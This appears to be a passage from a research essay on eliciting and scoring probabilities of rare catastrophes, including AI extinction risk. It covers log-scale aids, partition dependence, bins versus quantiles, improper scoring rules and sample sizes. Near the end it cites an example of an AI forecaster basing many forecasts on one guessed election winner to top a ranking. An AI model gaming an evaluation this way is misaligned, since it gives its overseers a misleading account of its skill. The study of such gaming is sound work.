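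The XPT's real forecasts show the same pattern as the invented ones. After conversion to yearly risks and removal of the zeros, the forecasts of extinction by AI have a mean of 0.12%, a median of 0.013% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.0055%. The mean is 22 times the geometric mean of odds. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled Americans on the same subject, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%.

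The right way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If each has a different theory of the world and each theory is equally likely to be correct, the mean is the correct probability, just as it is for one person who is unsure between several values. If they share roughly the same evidence and are as likely to put too many zeros in their estimates as too few, the geometric mean comes closer to what the evidence supports. XPT participants seem to have disagreed for both reasons. The median, which the institute reports, is a reasonable protection against careless or mischievous answers, but it isn't necessarily the probability that the group would accept after discussion.

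### Scales, ladders and comparisons

One remedy is a scale with more room at the bottom. On an ordinary line from 0 to 100%, everything below 1% takes up a hundredth of the length. Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2000), in *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance*, drew a magnifying glass over that part of the line and made the scale inside it logarithmic, so each step down divides the probability by ten. The aim was to reduce people's exaggerated perceptions of unlikely health events, according to Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005) in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*.

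IMI PROTECT's *An example of magnifying effect on a risk scale*, from a European research project on the safety of medicines, reports that people who use the magnifier rate small risks as less likely. It also warns that mixing two kinds of scale can mislead. Cutting a risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 may look as large an improvement as cutting it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, although the first spares 90 people in every thousand and the second spares nine. A scale that lowers estimates is an improvement only if the estimates were too high. Researchers can check this for diseases, where they know the true rates, but not for extinction.

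IMI PROTECT's *Introduction to risk ladders and risk scales* describes a risk ladder as a scale of probabilities from very low to very high, with some marked by everyday dangers such as driving or taking a bath. The institute's ten reference events were a ladder of this kind. Persoskie and Downs give the best evidence on using ladders to elicit estimates, and it is mixed. Comparison risks reduced the worst overestimates, but they did not make people's numbers agree better with their ratings of the same risks on other scales. A ladder therefore seems to spread answers over a wider range without making them more consistent, and the choice of comparison risks may itself influence the answers.

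The remaining option is to replace the number with a paired comparison, in which the forecaster says only which of two events is more likely. An interviewer could begin by asking whether extinction by AI before 2100 is more or less likely than an event with a probability of about 1 in 4,500, which is halfway between 1 in 2 and 1 in 10 million on a logarithmic scale. Each answer halves the remaining range on that scale, so after three answers the top of the range is only about seven times the bottom. The public gave AI a nearly constant share in the two XPT surveys, which is a small reason to hope that people compare dangers better than they quantify them.

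Comparisons have been hard to use in practice, though. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a Dutch project on cancer of the oesophagus that needed several thousand probabilities from medical experts. The researchers tried lotteries, but the experts found many of them hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical, and the method took far too long. Asking the experts to picture a hundred patients also failed, because the cancer is uncommon in the Netherlands and they struggled to imagine that many patients with the same characteristics. A plain line marked 0, 0.5 and 1 gave them too little guidance, and they tended to space their marks to make the line look neat.

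The time would matter less for a handful of extinction questions. One reader who replied to the institute's call for ideas suggested asking first for the power of ten, for example whether the risk lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a precise figure. The same reader wanted interviewers to show forecasters what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% to extinction by any biological cause and 0.8% to extinction by a natural pandemic has implied that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk, and may want to change one of the numbers. This kind of check can reveal a contradiction between two answers, but not an error they share.

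## How bins and quantiles handle the extreme end of a forecast

A single probability covers one event at one threshold. To cover the whole range of possible harm, organisers can ask for a binned or a quantile forecast. In a binned forecast, the forecaster divides 100% among ranges of outcomes. In a quantile forecast, she is given a few fixed probabilities, such as 5%, 50% and 95%, and for each one she gives the value she thinks the outcome has that chance of falling below. Both formats work better in the middle of the range than at the extreme.

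### The open top bin

The highest bin usually has no upper limit. In FluSight, a flu-forecasting contest that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since 2013, teams predicted the percentage of outpatients who would have a flu-like illness. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* (Osthus, 2022) describes one bin for every tenth of a percentage point up to 13%, and a single bin for everything from 13% to 100%. The last bin started at the highest value previously observed, according to *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* (Turtle, Riley and colleagues, 2021). A bad winter at 14% and a pandemic at 60% would therefore have counted as the same outcome, and a team that feared only one of them could not show this in its forecast.

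For AI, how the probability is spread within the top bin can matter more than the total assigned to it. Suppose a panel puts 2% on a top bin that starts at a million deaths, and a reader wants the probability of at least 800 million. The forecast is consistent with 0.0025% if the number of deaths has a heavy tail with a shape parameter of 1, with 0.000003% if the shape parameter is 0.5, and with nearly the full 2% if the panel was thinking mainly of AI killing everyone.

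### The pull towards equal shares

The number of bins also affects the answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among the categories offered, which they call partition dependence. They attribute this to people starting with the same probability for every category and adjusting too little for what they know.

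*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the result as a mixture of what a person believes about an event and an equal share. With *n* categories and a weight *w* on equal shares,

reported probability = (1 − w) × belief + w ÷ n

The table uses an illustrative weight of 20% and assumes that the extra bins in the last column all lie below the top bin.

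| Belief about the top bin | Reported with five bins | Reported with ten bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 12% | 10% |
| 30% | 28% | 26% |

The pull hardly affects a belief of 10% or 30%, but it multiplies a belief of 0.1% by about 40. It also hides differences between low probabilities. Two people whose beliefs differ a hundredfold, 0.001% and 0.1%, both report about 4%.

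Splitting the top bin to recover the missing detail strengthens the pull. If the organiser splits the top bin of five into three, making seven bins, the person who believes 0.1% now reports a total of 8.7% for the top three.

If everyone gave equal shares a constant 20% weight, nobody would report less than 10% on a yes-or-no question. On such questions, some XPT participants gave extinction by AI a probability of one in a million or less, so the constant weight is wrong at least for them. People who have thought about a risk, or who are used to probabilities, probably adjust much further from equal shares, but nobody has measured how far AI experts adjust.

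If the formula is roughly right for other people, an organiser can remove some of the pull by asking separately for the chance of more than 100 deaths and the chance of more than a million, then subtracting the second answer from the first. Each answer includes the same 10 points of pull, so these cancel, and the difference is only a fifth too small. This works for the range between two thresholds but not for the top bin, which has no higher threshold to subtract.

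### Five classes of harm from AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five severity bins to cover the five years to September 2030. The bins covered ten kinds of harm. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

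| Class | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

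A loss of $50 billion fits none of these classes. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the resulting gap to avoid adding a sixth class. The catastrophic class includes extinction, but also power cuts across several countries, a total surveillance state and the permanent end of democracy. An expert who put 20 points there could have meant any of these.

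An equal split would put 20% in each class, so partition dependence would raise any answer below 20% and lower any answer above it. It can't have raised the highest average for a catastrophe, which was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Competitive races between developers averaged 16.6%, and false information 12.8%. With the illustrative 20% weight on equal shares, those two averages would correspond to beliefs of 15.8% and 11%, still above 10%. Only risks reported at between 10% and 12% would fall below 10%. The weight on equal shares would have to be 47% to turn a belief of 1% into a report of 10%.

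The smallest figures are more doubtful. Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to assume that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, and the estimated chance of catastrophe was still at least 5% for all 24 risks. With a 20% weight, a report of 5% would correspond to a belief of 1.25%. Partition dependence would produce a shared minimum like this, but so would experts who were worried about every risk.

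There is no direct evidence that the format raised the results, because every expert saw the same five classes and the study has no other format to compare. At least one expert did not spread points across all the classes, putting 70% on substantial harm from discrimination by AI, 30% on severe harm and nothing on the other three. The experts also changed their answers a lot between scenarios. With precautions, their average for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%, which would be unlikely if they were just spreading their points around.

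Other features of the study could also have raised the figures. Some experts nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own field, where they may be most concerned. Saeri and colleagues report averages instead of medians, and only 34 experts claimed relevant knowledge of environmental harm. They also point out that the XPT and similar exercises, which used a much higher threshold, gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030.

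A closer comparison is LEAP's smaller event, at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, to which its experts' medians imply a chance of about 15% by 2031. Both panels used the same damage threshold, and any event that kills a million people also meets LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths, yet the Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities alone a higher probability. Some of the difference must come from harms that LEAP did not count, such as the loss of democracy, and the panels had different members. The format could explain the rest, and an experiment that gave half of such a panel ten classes would help to settle whether it does.

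Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that 10% is only a reference level, and that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it. They also warn against reading the result as a high probability that at least one of the 18 catastrophes happens, since they did not ask about that and the risks are probably correlated. But their main text argues that many risk-management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", and MIT's public summary leads with the count of 18. The count depends too much on wording to support a legal threshold. The finding that dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons rank near the top is more reliable, because the experts rated every risk on the same scale.

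### Scores that take account of distance

An organiser scoring a binned forecast has to decide whether near misses count. The log score ignores them, because it uses only the probability of the bin that came true. Suppose the worst of five bins comes true. One forecaster gave it 10% and put the other 90% on the bin just below, while another gave it 10% and put 90% on the lowest bin. Both get a log score of 2.30, although the first gave a much better warning.

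The ranked probability score distinguishes the two forecasters. It applies the Brier score to each boundary between bins, comparing the probability the forecaster put below the boundary with whether the outcome fell below it, and adds up the results. The first forecaster scores 0.81 because they were badly wrong only about the highest boundary, while the second scores 3.24 because they were equally wrong about all four.

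For a quantity such as deaths or dollars, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same at every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most *x*, *y* is the observed value, and the bracket is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The score has the same units as the quantity. If the forecaster gives a single value with complete certainty, the CRPS is the size of her error.

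The CRPS never becomes infinite, which can be a weakness when the extreme matters most. Take two forecasters who both think AI will kill either nobody or 800 million people. One gives the disaster a probability of 0.1% and the other 0.001%. If it happens, their CRPS values are 798.4 million and 799.98 million deaths, a difference of 0.2%. Their log scores would be 6.9 and 11.5. Meteorologists have versions of the CRPS that give extra weight to high thresholds, though these have their own complications.

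Quantile forecasts need a different calculation, and the basic one is the pinball loss. Suppose a hospital planner gives 200 admissions as her 95% quantile, meaning she sees a 5% chance that the true number will be higher. If the outcome is below 200, she loses 0.05 for each admission below it. If the outcome is above 200, she loses 0.95 for each admission above it. Raising her figure by one adds 0.05 to her loss when the outcome is lower and reduces it by 0.95 when the outcome is higher. These effects balance when the chance of a higher outcome is 5%, so she minimizes her expected loss by reporting her true 95% quantile. Some papers double the loss, which makes no important difference.

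Two quantiles of a forecast form an interval. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an interval meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. A 90% interval from 50 to 200 admissions scores 150 if the outcome is 150. If the outcome is 250, it scores 150 + 20 × 50 = 1,150.

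The weighted interval score combines several such intervals with the error of the median, multiplying each interval's score by α/2. With many evenly spaced intervals it is almost equal to the CRPS. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for evaluating epidemic forecasts. It splits into the width of the intervals and separate penalties for forecasts that were too low and too high, which helps explain its popularity. But the weights cancel the steep penalties for outcomes outside wide intervals, so each extra unit of error far out in the tail adds about one unit to the score, as in the CRPS.

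Bracher and colleagues give an example where the choice of score changes which forecast wins. Two forecasts of hospital beds have averages of 60 and 80, and the first is more spread out. The actual number is 190. The second forecast gets the better weighted interval score, 87.8 compared with 103.9, because its values were closer to 190. The first gets the better log score because it gave exactly 190 a higher probability, about 1 in 12,000 compared with 1 in 16,000.

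Bracher and colleagues prefer the interval score for a planner, because the second forecast would have led the planner to prepare more beds. They suggest the log score where a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences, which seems to be true of catastrophes. When they compared 26 models from the 2016–17 FluSight season, two did well on the interval-based scores and exceptionally badly on the log score, because their central estimates were good but their tails were too light.

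### How FluSight's score could be gamed

FluSight scored binned forecasts with a modified log score. Being wrong by a tenth of a percentage point makes no difference to a public health official, so CDC added the probabilities of neighbouring bins to the probability of the correct one. In the example in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, a team gives 20%, 30% and 10% to weeks 44, 45 and 46 as the start of the flu season. The season starts in week 45, and the team gets credit for all 60%, for a log score of 0.51 instead of 1.20. (CDC left the logarithm negative in its published scores, so a higher number was better.) In later seasons, CDC counted five bins on each side for the level of illness.

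Bracher (2019) proved in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* that this score is improper. Adding up neighbouring bins blurs the forecast before the ordinary log score is applied. The ordinary log score is proper, so a team gets its best expected result when the blurred forecast matches its beliefs, which requires submitting a forecast sharper than those beliefs.

In his simplest example, a team thinks the season is equally likely to peak in week 3, 4 or 5. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.27, but if the team claims to be certain of week 4, it gets a perfect score of zero whichever of the three weeks is right. Another of his examples is more worrying for forecasts of extremes.

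| Peak week | What the team believes | Forecast with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 8.3% | 0% |

The team improves its expected score from 0.447 to 0.375 by deleting both tails, which together hold a sixth of its probability. In a third case, a team that believes week 2 has a 60% chance and week 3 a 20% chance does best by reporting about 91% for week 3.

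Bracher applied the trick to real forecasts by a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the strongest in the contest. The distorted versions scored better on all seven targets for the 2016–17 season. For the level of illness one week ahead, the average score improved from 0.30 to 0.19. The distorted forecasts had gaps and spikes that would have made them useless to a health department. Bracher strongly doubted that anyone had cheated on purpose, but thought teams could distort their forecasts by accident if they tuned their models to the contest's score. According to *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S*, a group of teams called the FluSight Network did optimise its combined forecasts for the modified score. However, it had optimised most of the underlying models for the proper score, and it never altered forecasts to exploit the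 rule.

Because the log score has no upper limit, CDC capped the worst score in the contest at 10, the same score a team got for submitting no forecast. Bracher and colleagues note that this cap makes the log score improper, even without the credit for neighbouring bins.

The limit distorts reports only at very small probabilities. Suppose a team believes an outcome has probability *q*. If it reports *q* honestly, the outcome adds about q × (−ln q) to its expected loss, and the team loses roughly another *q* because it has less probability to give to other outcomes. If it reports zero, its expected loss is 10 × q. Honesty is better only when −ln q is below 9, which means *q* is above about 1 in 8,100. For anything rarer, a team does best by reporting zero. A contest on AI risk with the same limit would give a forecaster who believed in a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction a better expected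 score for reporting zero.

From the 2019–20 season, CDC counted only the probability a forecast gave to the bin that came true. Turtle and colleagues credit this change to Bracher's work and the reply to it. They kept the older score for their own tests and note that forecasts tended to score worse on it in more severe seasons. One likely reason is that forecasts of high values are more uncertain, so a team has to spread its probability over more bins of the same width.

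### The move to quantiles

Covid-19 made bins impractical because deaths varied enormously between places and from week to week, and nobody had time to design suitable ranges. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams for CDC, asked instead for 23 quantiles from 1% to 99%. FluSight later adopted quantiles for hospital admissions. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) compared the teams using the weighted interval score and found that only six of 23 models beat a simple baseline in the first season. According to the RSV Forecast Hub, it and the hubs for flu and Covid all require quantiles. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) still presents the quantiles to the public as intervals around a median.

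Organisers who switch from bins to quantiles can't easily keep the log score, because it needs the probability of the exact outcome. An analyst can make a reasonable guess at that probability between two quantiles, but she has to invent the tail beyond the outermost ones. Bracher and colleagues calculate that an outcome would fall in an invented tail about once a week for a perfectly calibrated model covering the 50 states, since one outcome in 50 falls outside a 98% interval. The invented tail would then have a large effect on the average score. They considered asking for more extreme quantiles but thought forecasters might not be comfortable giving them.

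### Testing bins against quantiles

Zhu and colleagues compared the two formats to see which more reliably identifies good forecasters. Over five surveys, 1,147 people recruited online answered 36 questions about quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In one format, they divided 100% among five bins, from "less than 80" to "95 or more" roubles. In the other, they gave their 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles.

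| Measure of reliability | Five bins | Five quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between questions about who is accurate, first survey (1 is perfect) | 0.06 to 0.50 | 0.54 to 0.71 |
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Variation in accuracy in those two surveys explained by the three in between | 17% | 66% |

The first row gives a range because results differed across question sets. Quantiles were ahead on every set. With bins, a good score in one survey was only weak evidence that the person would do well in another.

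Their simulations help explain why. When an outcome was ordinary, most simulated forecasters got similar scores in the binned format, so the scores revealed little about skill. When the outcome was a surprise, only poor forecasters who had luckily put an extreme probability on the right bin could get a perfect score. This is a problem for anyone trying to find good judges of catastrophe by looking at who predicted the last shock.

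Quantiles were harder to use, however. Some participants gave impossible answers, such as a 95% quantile below their 75% quantile. The experiment also measured whether the same people kept doing well, which is different from whether their forecasts were accurate. Zhu and colleagues had to use different scoring rules for the two formats, a version of the Brier score for bins and another score for quantiles, so part of the advantage of quantiles may come from the scoring. For picking skilled forecasters on ordinary questions, the evidence still clearly favours quantiles.

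### Beyond the last quantile

A forecaster whose highest quantile is 95% hasn't described the worst 5% of outcomes, so a 1-in-1,000 event could be anywhere above her last number. Two people could submit the same quantiles for the yearly damage from AI, the highest being $10 billion at 95%. If one assumes a heavy tail with a shape parameter of 0.5, she thinks there is a 0.05% chance of damage above $100 billion. If the other assumes a shape parameter of 1, he thinks the chance is 0.5%. They disagree by a factor of ten about the event that matters most, but they will get the same score whatever happens.

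Adding a 99.9% quantile would reveal the disagreement, since she would answer about $71 billion and he $500 billion. Checking their answers would be very slow, because an honest forecaster expects the outcome to exceed that quantile only once in a thousand questions.

One advantage of bins is that the organiser chooses where each one starts. If she starts one at 800 million deaths, the forecaster has to give a probability for that event, however distorted. LEAP already asks about the catastrophe and the smaller event, and a few more thresholds between them would show how quickly each expert thinks the probability falls as severity increases. Asking about each threshold separately would keep forecasters from splitting probability equally among many bins, though their answers to yes-or-no questions could still be pulled towards 50%.

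## How far scores can separate one small probability from another

Organisers can calculate in advance how many questions they need to tell two forecasters of rare events apart. Suppose events of a certain kind have a true probability of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%.

### The excess score

Write *q* for the true probability and *p* for the forecast. By the same algebra that proves the Brier score proper, the expected Brier score is

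(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A forecaster's expected score has two parts. The first is the excess score, the loss from being wrong about the probability. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and is the same for everybody.

For the log score, the expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The truthful forecaster's loss is the same expression with *q* in place of *p*, and subtracting it leaves

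excess log score = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Statisticians call this quantity relative entropy, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the forecast equals the true probability and positive otherwise. Some papers take logarithms to base 2 and report "excess bits", which are about 1.44 times larger. For the rival who says 0.1%, the two excess scores are

Brier: (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081

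Log: 0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.02303 − 0.00896 = 0.0141

The truthful forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0099 and her expected log score is 0.056. The rival's expected Brier score is less than 1% worse, while his expected log score is 25% worse.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains the log version in terms of betting. Suppose the rival acts as a bookmaker and offers odds that would be fair if his 0.1% were right. The truthful forecaster's best long-run strategy is to stake 0.9% of her bank on every event. She loses the stake 99 times in 100 and multiplies her bank by ten the other time, so her bank grows by about 1.4% a question on average, which equals the rival's excess log score.

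Nobody knows the true probability of a real event, so a forecast's excess score can't be calculated directly. But when two forecasters answer the same questions, the uncertainty term cancels, and the gap between their average scores estimates the gap between their excess scores. Researchers can also use simulated events, whose probabilities they can measure. *ForecastBench-Sim* stops a computer game at some point, replays it 1,000 times with different random numbers, and takes the share of replays in which an event occurs as its true probability. Each replay is another resolution of the same question. A thousand replays are enough to show roughly whether an event has a 1% or a 0.1% chance, but a one-in-a-million event usually won't occur in any of them.

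### How many questions it takes

On any one question, the truthful forecaster's lead over her rival depends on whether the event happens.

| Her lead on one question | If it happens (1%) | If it doesn't (99%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0179 | −0.000099 | 0.000081 | 0.00179 |
| Log score | 2.303 | −0.00905 | 0.0141 | 0.230 |

The forecaster who gives the higher probability scores slightly worse on 99 questions in 100 and recovers the whole loss on the other one. Under the log score, her gain from one event offsets her losses on about 250 questions where the event doesn't happen.

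The average lead over *n* independent questions has a standard error, its typical error from luck, equal to the standard deviation divided by √n. Her expected lead equals two standard errors when

n = (2 × standard deviation ÷ average lead)²

which gives about 1,070 questions by log score and 1,950 by Brier score. With that many, she would be ahead about 98% of the time. The observed lead would still fall short of two standard errors in about half of such contests, and an organiser who wanted an 80% chance of a lead that large would need about twice as many questions.

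The Brier score is slower to separate the two forecasters here because more events must happen before the truthful one leads. Under both scores, who leads depends only on how many events happen. The truthful forecaster leads by Brier score if more than 0.55% of the questions resolve yes, which is halfway between the two forecasts, and by log score if more than 0.39% do. She can therefore have worse luck and still lead by log score. If the rival were right, the log score's lower threshold would make it easier for the wrong forecaster to lead.

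Ordinary questions need far fewer resolutions. MacKay calculates that if events have a true probability of 50% and a forecaster is off by 10 percentage points, it takes 400 questions for the resulting gap in expected Brier score to equal two standard errors. Tournaments can still be too short to identify the best forecaster. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup tournament at the University of York by 0.002 over 64 matches, but he doubts that he deserved to and thinks a margin of about 0.02 would have been convincing.

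The number of questions needed grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the events. In every row of this table, the rival's forecast is a tenth of the true probability.

| True probability | Rival's forecast | Questions by log score | Questions by Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 99 | 178 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,070 | 1,950 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 10,800 | 19,700 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 108,000 | 198,000 |
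| One in a million | One in ten million | 10.8 million | 19.8 million |

The number of events needed hardly changes, at about 11 by log score and 20 by Brier. An organiser needs enough questions to include that many events. Smaller disagreements require more events, and separating 1% from 0.5% takes about 5,100 questions by log score, with about 51 events among them.

Two standard errors is a strict test. If the organiser is sure that one of the two forecasters is right, she can read the log scores as odds, because a total lead of L means that the outcomes were e^L times as probable under the leader's forecasts. The average lead reaches 20 to 1 after about 210 questions, by which point two events have typically happened. This result would be much more fragile, because there is a 12% chance that none of the 210 events happens, which would put the rival ahead.

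These numbers are far below the hundred million questions by log score, or the trillion by Brier score, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment needs more questions for two reasons. Their perfect forecaster and the one who never goes below 1% answer different questions, so the luck in their scores doesn't cancel. The true probabilities are also spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. If both answered the same questions, with probabilities still spread evenly, the better forecaster's expected lead would reach two standard errors after about 160,000 questions. If organisers also asked only about events with true probabilities below 1%, the number would fall to about 1,600.

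The error that worries Narayanan and Kapoor most, calling a one-in-a-million risk 1%, is even easier to detect. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, the probability that none of them happened would be about 5%, so a record of 300 such forecasts with no events would be evidence that the forecasts were too high. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ordinary track records contain too few rare events for this test, and that no contest could separate one in a million from one in ten million. For forecasts around 1%, though, the obstacle is finding several hundred comparable and independent questions.

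### Earthquake forecasts

Earthquake forecasting involves many questions about rare events. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project, divides a region into small cells and collects each model's probability of an earthquake in each cell over a set period. One five-year forecast for Italy had 8,993 cells, and more than 99% of such cells have no earthquake.

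Some of these experiments ranked models with the parimutuel gambling score, which works like a racetrack pool. In each cell, every model bets one unit, split between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" according to its forecast. Models then share the pot in proportion to what they bet on the outcome that occurred. The score was attractive because it allowed models to skip cells and could compare yes-or-no alarms with probabilities.

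Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that it is improper whenever three or more forecasts compete. If *m* is the average of all the forecasts, a forecaster who says *p* expects a profit per cell of

(p − m)(q − m) ÷ (m(1 − m))

Suppose three forecasters bet against each other on whether an earthquake will occur in each cell. The true probability is 1%, and they forecast 1%, 0.1% and 5%. The average forecast is about 2%, which is too high, so the forecaster who stakes the most on "no earthquake" has the highest expected winnings. The truthful forecaster expects to win 0.0054 per cell, while the one who says 0.1% expects to win 0.0100. With more data, the 0.1% forecaster becomes more likely to finish ahead of the truthful one.

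With two forecasts the score is proper and on average ranks them as the Brier score does. But seismologists had also used it to compare each model with a reference model and then ranked the models by their winnings, which brings the bias back. Serafini and colleagues tested this with 10,000 cells, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake. One model forecast 0.1%, a worse one 0.033%, and the reference 0.5%. They declared a winner only if the confidence interval for the difference between the two scores excluded zero.

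| Score | Better model wins | No clear winner | Worse model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 21% | 79% | 0.05% |
| Log | 30% | 70% | 0.05% |
| Gambling, against the reference | 0% | 67% | 33% |

10,000 cells were usually too few for either proper score. The better model predicts ten cells with earthquakes and the worse one about three, but a clear result required more than 12 such cells by Brier score or more than 11 by log score. By the two-standard-error calculation, showing that the better model is better would take about 26,000 cells by log score and 36,000 by Brier score. If each of Italy's cells had a 0.1% chance of an earthquake per five years, collecting 26,000 would take about 15 years.

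Serafini and colleagues also warn that the usual bell-curve approximation gives unreliable confidence intervals for the Brier score when events are this rare, because the distribution of the gap between two models' scores can have two peaks. The question counts above use the same kind of approximation, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

### Questions with a common cause

Earthquakes come in clusters, which violates the assumption that outcomes in neighbouring cells are independent. The evidence is therefore weaker than the same number of independent questions would provide.

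In the extreme case, a hundred questions share one cause. Each asks whether a different country will default on its debt this year, with a 1% chance, and all the defaults would come from the same global crash. If the questions were independent, at least one country would default in 63% of years, and in those years a forecaster who said 1% would outscore a rival who said 0.1%. With a single cause, no country defaults in 99 years out of 100, and the rival scores better in all of them. In the other year, all hundred countries default and the rival scores far worse.

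Most cases lie between these extremes. If questions come in groups of *m* and any two in a group have correlation *r*, the number of questions needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With groups of 20 questions and a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in the same group, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 4.8, from 1,070 to about 5,100. At that correlation, once one event in a group has happened, any other has a 21% chance of happening instead of 1%. Serafini and colleagues suggest the Diebold–Mariano test for such data because it accounts for the correlation between successive score differences.

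When many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster can also gamble on that event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of an AI model in September 2024 that has to forecast many political and economic events of 2025. A careful model would make forecasts for each possible winner of the US presidential election and average them. A model that bases its forecasts on one winner has about an even chance of excellent scores on dozens of questions, and so a better chance of topping the ranking. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several periods, each affected by a different election or crisis, so that one lucky guess can't decide the ranking. It adds that an event like Covid-19 affects almost every question about the world, however many questions an organiser writes.

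### The cost of a zero

When an event's true probability is 1%, a forecaster who says 0% does only slightly worse by the Brier score than one who says 0.1%, with an expected excess loss of 0.0001 compared with 0.000081. By the log score, his expected loss is infinite, because if one such event happens, no later forecasts can repair his score.

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) argues that the infinite penalty is correct and that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. In his example, an event happens one time in ten, and one forecaster always says 0% while another always says 25%. The Brier score ranks the first forecaster higher, by 1/80, even though every occurrence of the event proves that forecaster wrong. Whenever the true probability is below 50%, the Brier score ranks zero above any forecast more than twice the true probability, so for a one-in-1,000 event,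 a forecast of zero beats a forecast of one in 400. Jewson accepts that he can't prove mathematically that this is wrong, and appeals to intuition. MacKay compares the forecaster who says zero to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and goes bankrupt, which an infinite loss describes accurately.

Even when its penalties are finite, the log score also punishes underestimating a small probability more than overestimating it by the same amount. If the truth is 1%, forecasts of 1.9% and 0.1% are both off by 0.9 points, and both have an excess Brier score of 0.000081. Their excess log scores are 0.0026 and 0.0141, so the penalty for the underestimate is more than five times as large. Machete (2012) proves in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that, when there are two possible outcomes and two forecasts miss the truth by the same amount in opposite directions, the one closer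 to 50% gets the better expected log score. Honest forecasts still score best. The asymmetry matters only when everyone is somewhat wrong, and then it favours caution about disasters. Serafini and colleagues think this may suit alarm systems, where false confidence can lead to deaths, while the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence does less harm.

The main argument against an infinite penalty is that it lets one question outweigh a thousand others, even if that question was resolved incorrectly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that an AI search system resolved 1% to 5% of questions incorrectly. If a forecaster correctly gives 0% to a hundred impossible events, then with a 1% error rate there is a 63% chance that at least one is mistakenly resolved "yes" and she receives the infinite penalty.

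In statistics, Cromwell's rule forbids forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. Organisers often go further and set a lowest allowed forecast, but then scores can't distinguish between forecasts below that minimum. ForecastBench-Sim, for example, raises forecasts below 0.1% to 0.1% before calculating the log score, so forecasts of one in 1,000 and one in a million get the same score.

The infinite penalty for a forecast of zero also applies only if the event happens. A forecaster who answers zero on a hundred questions about events with a true probability of 1% has a 63% chance of being wrong at least once. If the true probability is one in a million, that chance is 0.01%, so the forecaster will almost always finish with a perfect score.

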